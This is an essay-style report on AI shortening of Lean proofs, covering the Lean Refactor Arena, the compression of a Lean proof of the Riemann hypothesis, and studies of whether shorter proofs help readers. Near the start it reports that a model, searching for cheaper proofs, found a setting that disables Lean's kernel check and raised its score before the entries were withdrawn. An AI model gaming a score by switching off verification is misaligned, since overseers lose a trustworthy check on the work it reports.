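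The Arena's proofs are not typical of Lean code. In Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing*, the organisers ask for long proofs that are slow to check, because a short proof leaves nothing to improve. Half of the 60 proofs have more than about 1,100 tokens, but none has more than 5,538, so the competition gives little evidence about shortening a proof as large as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

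It also gave an example of how a search can exploit its own score. While looking for proofs that Lean could process with less work, one model found a setting that turns off Lean's kernel check. Cheng tested this setting on four problems, and the overall score rose from 86.2 to 87.1. The proofs took less work because Lean was skipping the step that makes a formal proof trustworthy. Cheng withdrew those versions.

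### What the missing tokens contained

Some of the removed text was useless, such as tactics that did nothing, but automatic tactics also let a model remove useful text. One miniF2F problem is to prove that abc = −56, given 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19. The original 214-token proof subtracts the equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, derives a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies them. The shortened proof has 11 tokens. It states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to an arithmetic tactic, so the values of b and c never appear.

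A shortened proof can lose its main idea. A Putnam problem defines a sequence by a₀ = 1, a₁ = 2 and aₙ = 4aₙ₋₁ − aₙ₋₂, and part of the task is to prove that 181 divides a₂₀₁₅. The original 324-token proof first shows that aₙ₊₁₀ and −aₙ leave the same remainder when divided by 181. Since a₅ = 362 = 2 × 181, it follows that 181 also divides a₁₅, a₂₅ and so on up to a₂₀₁₅. The shortened 82-token proof shows directly that 181 divides every tenth term from a₅ on. An arithmetic tactic carries out each jump of ten terms, and the proof never states the general relation between aₙ₊₁₀ and −aₙ. That relation explains the result, and a reader could use it to find the remainder of any other term.

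Bourigault's program has a rule against replacing a single step with an automatic tactic if the proof's author named a particular lemma or wrote out a particular expression in that step. The trained language model had no such rule. On AI-written solutions to the 2025 Putnam, most of the model's replacements that used tactics from the program's list would have broken it. When Bourigault enforced the rule, the total reduction fell from 3.65 to 2.38 per cent.

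Other savings depend only on how the Arena counts tokens. To extract part of a combined statement, a Lean proof can name the part or refer to it by position, as in "t.2.1", which the Arena counts as one token. Cheng notes that several of the entry's easiest rewrites "change no proof idea at all". They raise the score, but a reader has to work out what "t.2.1" refers to.

Other systems from 2026, such as *Proof-Refactor*, reorganise generated proofs into modular parts instead. Gu and colleagues present shortening partly as a way to fix proofs that people find hard to understand. Lu and colleagues infer that their shortened proofs are more readable, since many of them rely on fewer other results. Neither group tested its proofs on human readers, nor did Bourigault, who doesn't claim that the program's output is easier to read.

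## What did shortening the proof of the Riemann hypothesis achieve?

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than anything in the Lean Refactor Arena. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was about 17.4 million lines long. Five days later his colleagues published a version with about 76,000 lines of code. Mathematicians had spent those five days trying to understand the original, so we can get some idea of what the shortening contributed.

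### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough s and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. About n/log n of the numbers below n are prime, and the positions of the zeros determine how far the true count can differ from such estimates. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

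He released 175,187 files of Lean code and a four-page announcement, but no paper explaining the argument. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, the code was about seven times the size of mathlib, and only one file contained any comments.

Lean's developers and the mathlib community announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. The theorem uses mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, not a similar-looking one. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

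The length of the proof did little to delay its verification. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all the files had compiled by the afternoon of 20 November. One checker, nanoda, then went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

The length was a much bigger problem for people, and a joke made it look worse. Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he explained that he hadn't expected anyone to take the figure seriously. According to Business Standard, he had used the Lean code to generate as long a text as he could, and thought the absurdly pedantic wording of its main theorem would show that he was joking. He also admitted that the code itself was "full of garbage" and said that much of it might be unnecessary.

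After the retraction, ITHome still used the figure to estimate that a proof with 76,000 lines of code would fill just under 1,300 pages, by assuming the same number of lines per page as in Alpöge's text. He had padded that text on purpose, so the estimate is worthless.

### Deleting what nothing uses

The rh-trim project aimed to check the proof, map its structure and shorten it. ITHome reports that the project's tools deleted code that the final theorems don't rely on, directly or indirectly. This could remove only about 8 per cent of the code, and the shortened version never compiled.

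The program found little to delete in code full of garbage because a roundabout proof can use every one of its steps. Suppose one file defines f(x) as 2x, a second defines g(x) as x/2, and a third proves ten facts about g(f(x)) that later files use. The program keeps all of this because every part is used. But someone who writes out the definitions sees that g(f(x)) is just x, so the ten facts are hardly worth stating.

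The map was more useful than the deletions. It showed that the final argument is only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, and many of these belong to well-established theories that nobody had yet added to mathlib. A paper could cite each of these theories in a sentence. A reader therefore has far less new mathematics to learn than the 17.4 million lines suggest, even before anyone simplifies the proof.

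### Rebuilding the proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and several colleagues released two shorter proofs in the repository *grh-lean*. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people involved gave directions and advice.

Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but he described the main idea. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then reorganized the result into definitions and lemmas. This let them simplify across the boundaries between files, as with f and g above. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. One of these let them drop everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about number systems built from roots of 1.

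The procedure resembles cut elimination followed by cut introduction, though Sernau expanded definitions and may not have expanded every lemma. Fully expanding a proof this large would presumably be impossible because expanded proofs grow so quickly.

People usually give the reduction as 99.6 per cent, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The 76,000 excludes comments and blank lines, but the 17.4 million apparently includes them, since Sernau gave the original's length as about 15 million lines. The table is based on the assumption that his figure counts only code.

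| | Original | Readable version | Compact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | 792 |
| Lines of code | about 15 million | about 300,000 | about 76,000 |
| All lines | about 17.4 million | about 477,000 | about 113,000 |

On this reading, the compact version is about 200 times shorter than the original in lines of code and about 150 times shorter in total, rather than the 230 times that the usual comparison suggests. If rh-trim's 6.6 per cent refers to lines, the final argument alone took up more than a million lines in the original, far more than the whole compact proof.

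The shorter proof is also easier to check and reuse. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. ITHome reports that the shorter version takes one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if mathlib is already compiled. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking both. His tests of the shorter version finished on 26 November, and six checkers agreed that it proves the same five theorems as the original. Sernau's team released it under an open licence, which the original lacked, so anyone may modify and share it.

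Nobody has shown that 76,000 lines is close to the minimum. One commenter quoted by ITHome had been working on a shorter proof with a $100 ChatGPT subscription and a single AI agent. The commenter estimated that it was about 70 per cent finished, at 35,000 lines. At that rate the complete proof would have had 50,000 lines, although the last part of a proof can easily be the longest.

### Why the readable version is longer

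Sernau's team wrote the compact version to have as few lines of code as possible and the readable one for people to study. The readable version is about four times as long by either count in the table.

Code accounts for over 60 per cent of the difference in length between the readable and compact versions. The readable version has about 224,000 more lines of code, and about 177,000 lines of comments and blank space compared with 37,000 in the compact version. Claude and the team evidently thought that a reader needed the proof itself laid out differently, as well as more notes.

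Some of the extra lines may be trivial, because Lean programmers can often put several short commands on one line or give each its own. A token count would help to distinguish this formatting from useful intermediate steps.

Even the readable version is more than thirty times shorter than the original, so brevity and readability did not always conflict. Removing detours probably helped both. Below some length, though, the team could cut more lines only by giving up things they thought a reader would want. Their judgement is informative, but they didn't test it on readers. According to ITHome, they stressed that only machines had verified the new proof, that no mathematician had read it in full, and that no paper accompanied it.

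### What the argument looks like

Other people had begun writing explanations within hours of Alpöge's announcement. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the original Lean code, divides the argument into 14 components. The overall plan has three stages.

The first stage concerns a weighted count of primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

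G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The sum measures the primes up to y, and the remaining terms subtract its expected size. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a fixed number, log 2π.

The proof establishes this indirectly. It combines many such sums, each with a positive weight, and shows that the combination is at most y^(½+9ε) for all y between Y and Y^(3/2). Here ε can be arbitrarily small, and there are arbitrarily large suitable values of Y. This is only an upper limit, and the combination may be arbitrarily far below zero.

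The second stage uses analysis to turn the limit into information about zeros. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y^β, where β is the zero's real part. Suppose a zero had real part 0.6. With ε = 0.01, the limit grows like y^0.59, so that zero's wave would eventually outgrow it. The wave would rise and fall many times between Y and Y^(3/2), so it couldn't stay negative throughout. The proof separates this wave from all the others with the Mellin transform, a standard tool. It follows that no zero has real part greater than ½.

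The short last stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs every zero to the left of the line with one to the right. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left either.

An expert in number theory would find the second and third stages fairly familiar. According to the atlas, the difficulty is in the first stage, where the upper limit comes from. For sums of length x, that stage uses chains of about √x theta lifts, among other tools. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another.

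Rubinstein also published an outline of the argument in 15 steps, which the Czech site Root.cz summarises. It describes a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ is either 0 or at least 1,024 in absolute value, so if its absolute value is less than 1,000, it must be 0. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible, limits their size by other means, and derives its estimates from the conflict between their divisibility and their size. The construction uses elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together.

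At this point, a reader can explain roughly why the theorem is true but can't yet follow the steps of the proof.

### Explanations with a hole in the middle

srednja.hr, a Croatian education site, interviewed Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb, who led one of the teams writing up the proof. He said that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours, including his own team's, but that they covered only the outermost 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The main technical idea, the construction of an object called the theta tower, lay at the bottom of what he called a very deep logical hole. He thinks the most valuable mathematics is down there too.

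Rubinstein's longer account, written with the help of three AI systems, has a gap in the same area. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The account deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright.

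This still helps a reader, because thirteen separate statements are easier to work on than one archive of 17 million lines, and different specialists can work on different statements. The second version also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code relies on.

The Zagreb team then wrote an account of the whole proof. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to stop them getting lost in what Slijepčević called the original's complex and dirty structure. The team translated the code into prose, rearranged the logic of the proof and put it in a database, which he says mathematicians in Princeton, Paris and elsewhere are using.

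The write-up also revealed where some of the ideas had come from. Slijepčević says that key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the Lean code did not mention. Specialists can use this information to decide which papers to read, but the kernel doesn't need it to check a proof, and a program can shorten a proof without supplying it.

Root.cz describes two even longer accounts, one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki and another of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent person had fully reviewed either by the end of November.

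Most of what people are known to have learned in the first week came from reorganising the long original proof, though shortening the Lean code may have made later work easier. Rubinstein finished both versions of his draft before Sernau's team released the shorter proofs. The atlas links its steps to the original code, and the Zagreb team also reorganised the original. According to Root.cz, the two longest accounts let readers connect the mathematics to the original proof.

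The shorter proofs may be more useful for extending the result. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had adapted the method to the zeta functions of other number systems. Its Lean code compiles, but it assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly. The announcement came four days after the shorter proofs appeared, so the two may be connected, but there is no direct evidence that they are.

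### One idea that people did take away

The clearest example of a person understanding and restating an idea from this work is *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* (Zhang, 2026), a short note dated 22 November. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge had suggested a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne about equations over finite number systems, where mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. The footnote was extremely compressed, and an AI-generated expansion of it appeared online. Zhang found the expansion poorly polished and rewrote it.

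The heart of the argument is an estimate that a patient reader can follow. Take a prime q, and let e(x) be the point on the unit circle at x/q of a full turn. Let x₁, …, xₙ each run over the remainders 0, 1, …, q − 1, and consider the sum

S = Σ t₁(x₁) ⋯ tₙ(xₙ) e(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙ₋₁xₙ),

where t₁, …, tₙ are any functions whose values have absolute value at most 1. The sum has qⁿ terms, so its absolute value is at most qⁿ. In fact the terms cancel so thoroughly that it is at most q^((n+1)/2). With eight variables, that means q^4.5 instead of q⁸.

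To see why, sum over x₁ first, which turns t₁ into its Fourier transform, a function of x₂. Then multiply by t₂ and sum over x₂, which is another Fourier transform, and continue along the chain. Define the length of a function as the square root of the sum of its squared absolute values. Each Fourier transform multiplies the length by √q, and multiplying by one of the t's can't increase it. The n − 1 transforms therefore contribute a factor of q^((n−1)/2). The end functions t₁ and tₙ each have length at most √q, so together they contribute at most another factor of q.

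Zhang also explains why the products have to form a chain. With separate pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, the same reasoning gives only q⁶ for eight variables, which is too weak for what follows.

Deligne's theorem is that certain numbers α have absolute value at most B. Zhang uses the estimate to show that |α|ⁿ is at most Bⁿ times q^(3/2) for every n ≥ 2. Taking nth roots shows that |α| is at most B times q^(3/(2n)). As n grows, q^(3/(2n)) approaches 1, so |α| can't exceed B.

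A reader can follow this estimate, state its main idea in a sentence and try the chain of products on another problem. Zhang warns that only the analytic core is elementary, and the surrounding proof still needs advanced geometry. The AI-generated account had treated Deligne's general theorem directly. Zhang made the argument clearer partly by proving only the simplest case in the note, which already contains the main idea, and referring readers elsewhere for the standard steps to the general result.

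This was a side result from a simpler setting where Alpöge and Claude had developed ideas for the main proof. No one has yet treated the theta tower similarly.

### Now the work can begin

Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad told the New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away instead. Persiflage compares him to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf so that others can try to read it, and ends by saying that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

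On 25 November, the day the shorter proofs came out, the German newspaper taz reported in *KI löst Millenniumproblem* that nobody in the field seemed to have fully understood the argument. Soon afterwards, Techno-Science (2026) cautioned that shortening the code had not made the proof easy to understand.

Slijepčević, speaking about two weeks after the announcement, was more positive. He said that mathematicians had accepted the proof as correct and already understood its key elements well. A professional could now read and check all of it, though this would probably take several years. He says mathematicians, himself included, agree that it isn't the proof they want, and he believes a simpler one exists. Several elegant attempts at the Riemann hypothesis lack only one or two pieces, and his team is searching Claude and Alpöge's proof for an idea that would supply one.

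## Do people understand shorter proofs better?

The team that rebuilt the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made its readable version about four times as long as its compact one, but didn't test either on readers. Researchers have run such tests with other proofs, mostly short ones suitable for undergraduates. They have also asked mathematicians to describe proofs they had read, which gives some idea of what readers mean when they call a proof simple.

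### How mathematicians describe proofs

Mathematicians often link beauty with simplicity. Michael Atiyah, a Fields medallist, called elegance "more or less synonymous with simplicity". Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested this idea on 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students. Each participant thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

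Ratings of "beautiful" and "simple" had a correlation of 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise and fall together, and one near 0 means that they are unrelated. "Elegant" and "simple" had a correlation of 0.15. "Beautiful" correlated much more strongly with "elegant" (0.75) and "enlightening" (0.57).

Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for most of the pattern in the ratings. They found four and named them aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. An adjective's loading measures how closely its ratings follow a dimension, and a negative loading means that its ratings tend to fall as the dimension rises.

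| Adjective | Intricacy | Aesthetics | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.58 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Clear | −0.42 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Confusing | 0.57 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Explanatory | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Enlightening | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Insightful | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Participants tended to call less intricate proofs "simple" or "clear", but intricacy was almost unrelated to whether they called a proof "enlightening" or "insightful". The full set of loadings implies a correlation of roughly 0.24 between "simple" and "clear" but only 0.06 between "simple" and "enlightening". Mathematicians seem to find simple proofs somewhat easier to follow without learning more from them. But nobody measured the proofs, and a simple proof need not be short.

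Readers may also disagree about which proofs are simple. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to rate the same proof, and their ratings differed widely on all four dimensions. Comparing proofs may be more reliable than rating a single one. Mejia Ramos et al. (2021) found extremely high agreement when they asked 38 mathematicians to compare how well several proofs explained the same proposition.

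### Testing what readers understood

A reader can like a proof, or feel that they understand it, without being able to answer questions about it. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis had undergraduates read Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. The students rated the proof's aesthetic qualities and their own understanding, took a 12-question multiple-choice test, and summarised the proof in at most 40 words. Students who said they understood the proof well tended to rate its aesthetics higher, but test scores and summaries had almost no relation to those ratings. A reader's praise for a shortened proof is therefore weak evidence that they understood it.

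The largest experiment on the form of a proof tested Uri Leron's 1983 proposal to write proofs in levels. The top level summarises the main ideas, lower levels fill in the details, and short passages between levels explain why the proof proceeds as it does. Many educators recommended these structured proofs, and some wrote as if research had shown that they worked.

In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues recruited 300 mathematics students from leading American universities. Each student read one of two proofs, in either an ordinary or a structured version, and then answered questions without looking back at the proof. One proof used calculus to show that an equation has no solution except 0. The other showed that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The table gives the share of correct answers.

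| Task | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a good summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the idea to another setting | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Identify why a step holds | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the idea to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Students who read the structured versions were better at recognising a summary of the calculus proof but worse at applying the proof about primes to an example. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the ordinary version of the proof about primes gave students a procedure they could follow step by step, while the structured version split that procedure across levels. Students rated their own understanding about the same for both versions.

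In interviews before the experiment, most students complained that structured proofs jumped around. One student kept forgetting what an earlier statement was and drew arrows between the levels to keep track. The summaries helped mainly when students already knew the techniques in them.

Other ways of adding explanation have not clearly worked either. Fuller and colleagues describe a trial of e-proofs, on-screen proofs that highlight logical connections and explain them on request. Students who read an e-proof did no better on tests than students who read the same proof as plain text, and did worse than students who saw it in a lecture. Another trial used generic proofs, which work through one example in a way that applies to all the others. Students did better with these on less routine theorems, but only three or four students read the generic versions.

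The order of the material can matter too. Science texts often prove a principle before stating it. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990), in *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs*, found in three experiments with a total of 70 undergraduates that this order was harder for students to understand than the reverse.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length or uses proofs found by a machine. A structured proof adds summaries and reasons but also rearranges the steps, so experiments with structured proofs can't show whether the extra text helped or hurt. The readers were also students who had a few minutes, while specialists read the hardest machine-found proofs and may spend months on them.

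### Why a shorter proof might be easier

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a proof that requires a reader to remember fewer facts should be easier to follow. Length is only a rough guide to how much a reader must remember. In a 40-step calculation where each line depends only on the line before, a reader can forget everything but the current line. A 15-step proof whose last step combines ten earlier results is shorter but harder to keep in mind.

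Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2019), in *Functional explanation in mathematics*, use a basic model of how people think and remember to argue that an explanation is something that produces understanding. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, agree but criticise the idea that understanding consists of well-organised mental schemas. They think understanding comes from meeting specific explanatory goals. On either account, the value of a cut to a proof depends on its effect on readers, so the same cut can help one reader and hinder another.

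Shortening can also remove distractions. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, argues that a proof's size can measure how comprehensible it is, if size is measured relative to a shared library. Definitions and theorems in the library then add nothing to the proof's size, while repetition within the proof increases it. Letovsky's doctoral thesis in the 1980s was on software that replaced familiar patterns in computer programs with names, in the hope of making the programs easier to understand. He thinks that elegance, symmetry and abstraction often reduce size too, which is close to the thesis that human mathematics is the part of mathematics that compresses well.

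This proposal works best if the reader knows the library, since anyone who doesn't know a cited theorem has to learn it first. Letovsky also allows that comprehensibility and insight may be different things, and the ratings that Inglis and Aberdein collected suggest that they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) surveys several philosophical accounts of what makes a proof explain its theorem. Philip Kitcher's is the most favourable to brevity. He held that we explain things by deriving as many results as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. For example, the method of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs works for any evenly spaced list, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, so one pattern replaces any number of separate additions.

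But Kitcher's account applies to a whole body of results. If a list has only three terms, adding them directly is shorter than pairing them. A program that shortens proofs one theorem at a time won't select for arguments that also work for many other theorems.

### What shortening can take away

The most obvious drawback of a shorter proof is missing steps. Metamath users can write the shortest proof that p implies p in five characters, DD211, but readers have to work out the intermediate formula and the substitutions themselves.

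A proof can also keep every step and lose the reason for taking them. For example, x⁴ + 4 equals (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), and anyone can prove this by multiplying out the brackets. That proof is short and complete, but it gives no hint of how to find the factors. A slightly longer one starts by noticing that x⁴ + 4 would be a perfect square if it also contained 4x². Adding and subtracting this term gives

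x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2)² − (2x)²,

which is a difference of two squares and therefore factors. A reader can now apply the same method to x⁴ + 64 or x⁴ + x² + 1.

Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, define understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. On this account, multiplying out the brackets leaves the reader with little to reconstruct. Cutting a proof can help the reader by making the plan easier to see, or do harm by removing clues to it. A program that counts only tokens can't distinguish helpful cuts from harmful ones.

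Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and that changing the property should give proofs of related theorems. One of his examples was the proof that √2 isn't a fraction. If it were, there would be positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². That is impossible because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Replacing 2 with any other prime gives another theorem with the same proof.

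The more familiar proof doesn't rely on unique factorisation and shows that a and b must both be even, so the fraction was not in lowest terms. The first proof may well be shorter if it can cite unique factorisation and longer if it has to prove that theorem, but Steiner's reason for preferring the first proof is the same either way.

Marc Lange also thinks that explanation depends on using the right feature of a problem. In one of his examples, the problem is to find how many times the digit 7 appears in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The answer is 50,000. Lange (2025) points out in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics* that this total rests on a separate fact about each number, namely how many 7s it contains (none in 1, one in 7, and so on). A proof could simply count the 7s in every number.

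A better proof adds 0 to the list and writes every number with five digits, from 00000 to 99999. This adds no 7s. There are now 100,000 numbers and 500,000 digits, and by symmetry each of the ten digits appears equally often, so there are 50,000 7s. In Lean, the text of the counting proof could be very short, because a tactic can do the counting. A search that minimised tokens might well return it instead of the symmetry argument, even though only the symmetry argument explains why the answer is a round number.

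Steiner and Lange base their accounts largely on their own judgements about examples. Mejia Ramos et al. found that mathematicians' comparisons did not always match philosophers' claims about certain types of proof. Still, the examples show that a short proof can leave out a reason that a longer one gives.

These disagreements matter less if the only question is whether a theorem is true. In an essay that Enayat discusses, Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could settle any properly stated mathematical question. He argued that proofs would still have value because they contain methods, constructions and links to other problems that the theorem's statement leaves out. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, set a similar standard. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that mathematicians have a quota of theorems and proofs to fill, and saying that what counts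 is whether their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". By this standard, a shorter proof is better only if readers can do more with it.

The most useful part of a piece of mathematics may be its definitions rather than its proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems, which has a proof of only a few pages. The hard part was finding the definitions that made the proof so short. Other mathematicians later took up those definitions, and a 700-page book now develops the subject. The length of the proof is therefore a poor measure of the work's value.

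### Believing a long proof

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, argue that people can be confident in long proofs because the steps support one another in a network. Without that support, length might make a proof less convincing even if every part were clear. If each step independently had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of 700 steps would be more likely than not to contain an error.

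They built networks from 48 formal proofs in the proof assistant Coq and four texts written by people, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Their simulated reader either believes or disbelieves each claim. It starts out mildly inclined to believe, then repeatedly revises individual beliefs to fit the claims they depend on and the claims that depend on them. A plausible consequence can therefore increase the reader's confidence in the steps that led to it.

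As the chance of error at each step falls, the simulated reader's confidence rises sharply to near certainty. The Coq network for the four-colour theorem has 12,407 claims. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of error, a single chain of that length would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of being error-free. But in the simulation, average belief in the theorem was 98.9 per cent, because many separate routes connect the same claims.

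The same connections could also spread doubt through the whole proof. Viteri and DeDeo found that modules, groups of claims linked more closely to each other than to the rest, limit this spread. A reader can become confident in one module while still unsure about others. Changing beliefs about a whole module together was far easier than changing the same number of beliefs scattered across the proof.

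How a program shortens a proof might therefore matter more than how much it removes. Replacing repeated arguments with one lemma gives many later claims a shared support. Merging the lemmas into one dense argument could remove both that support and the boundaries between modules. Leaving out references might also make a proof less convincing. Wiles doesn't mention common lemmas every time he uses them, so the network has fewer connections, and the simulated reader's belief in his theorem was lower than for nearly all the Coq proofs.

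Viteri and DeDeo simulated their readers, and they studied belief, which is not the same as understanding. They also acknowledge that the same process could make people confident in a proof that contains a mistake.

### Short proofs about neural networks

Research on neural networks compares proof length and understanding more directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, though these were far smaller. On average, they answered correctly for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

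Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to calculate that percentage. The simplest method runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the proof is extremely long.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks worked. Each network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most. They also showed that they needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the network is correct on the input 3, 9, 40, 12 if it is correct on certain inputs made from 40, 12 and 3, and on others made from 40, 12 and 9.

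Even shorter proofs examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst about how they combine. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10, so the total is always 0. A proof that considers each part alone must allow for the first contributing 0 while the second contributes −10, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. A proof that also uses the fact that both parts depend on the same y can show that the total is 0. Gross and colleagues used a correction based on this idea.

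| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Examine parts separately, with the correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Examine parts separately, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

A guarantee is tighter when it is closer to the network's true accuracy. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower.

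The last column estimates how much of the network's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the quantities someone would still have to measure. Across the 102 proof methods Gross and colleagues devised, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. The parts of a proof they could not shorten also seemed to correspond to the parts of the network they did not understand. They also learned about the network from the short proofs. For instance, replacing one component with its average barely changed the guarantee, which showed that the component hardly depended on the last input number.

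How accurately a proof described the network mattered, as well as how short the proof was. Some short proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of a number. These proofs gave tighter guarantees for networks that fit this assumption more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

The method works poorly when small errors have to be combined. Gross and colleagues simplified several components separately, each with only a small error. But they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their bound on the total error was far larger than the real error and the guarantee was useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They also say that their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the networks.

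Later work has used the method mainly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that uses a proposed explanation of a network to calculate a guarantee. A good explanation gives a tight guarantee from a short calculation. The explanation can come from any other method, so the proof tests understanding that someone already claims to have.

### When a machine does the shortening

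In the work on neural networks, people understood the mechanism first and used that knowledge to write shorter proofs. The link between short proofs and understanding may be weaker when a program finds one by search, because the program can start without an explanation and may not produce one.

Whether a proof is short also depends on how length is measured. In the neural-network study, Gross and colleagues count every operation, so testing all the cases gives the longest proof. Counting Lean tokens leaves out the work inside a tactic, so testing all the cases can give one of the shortest. A language model can therefore shorten a Lean proof by hiding calculations inside a tactic, as in the 11-token proof that abc = −56.

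The neural-network proofs became shorter partly because they proved less, since a guarantee of 70 per cent is a weaker theorem than one of 95 per cent. A program that simplifies a Lean proof must still prove the same theorem. If the new proof takes much less work, and not just less text, the program has probably found some structure that the first proof did not use. Krympa's reduction of a proof from 151 steps to 10 is an example, because the new proof rests on one equation that a reader can remember.

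But perhaps only the program can detect the structure. The proof that XCB is a single axiom has only 25 steps, but that doesn't explain why its long formulas are useful. A person has to find the reason and put it into words.

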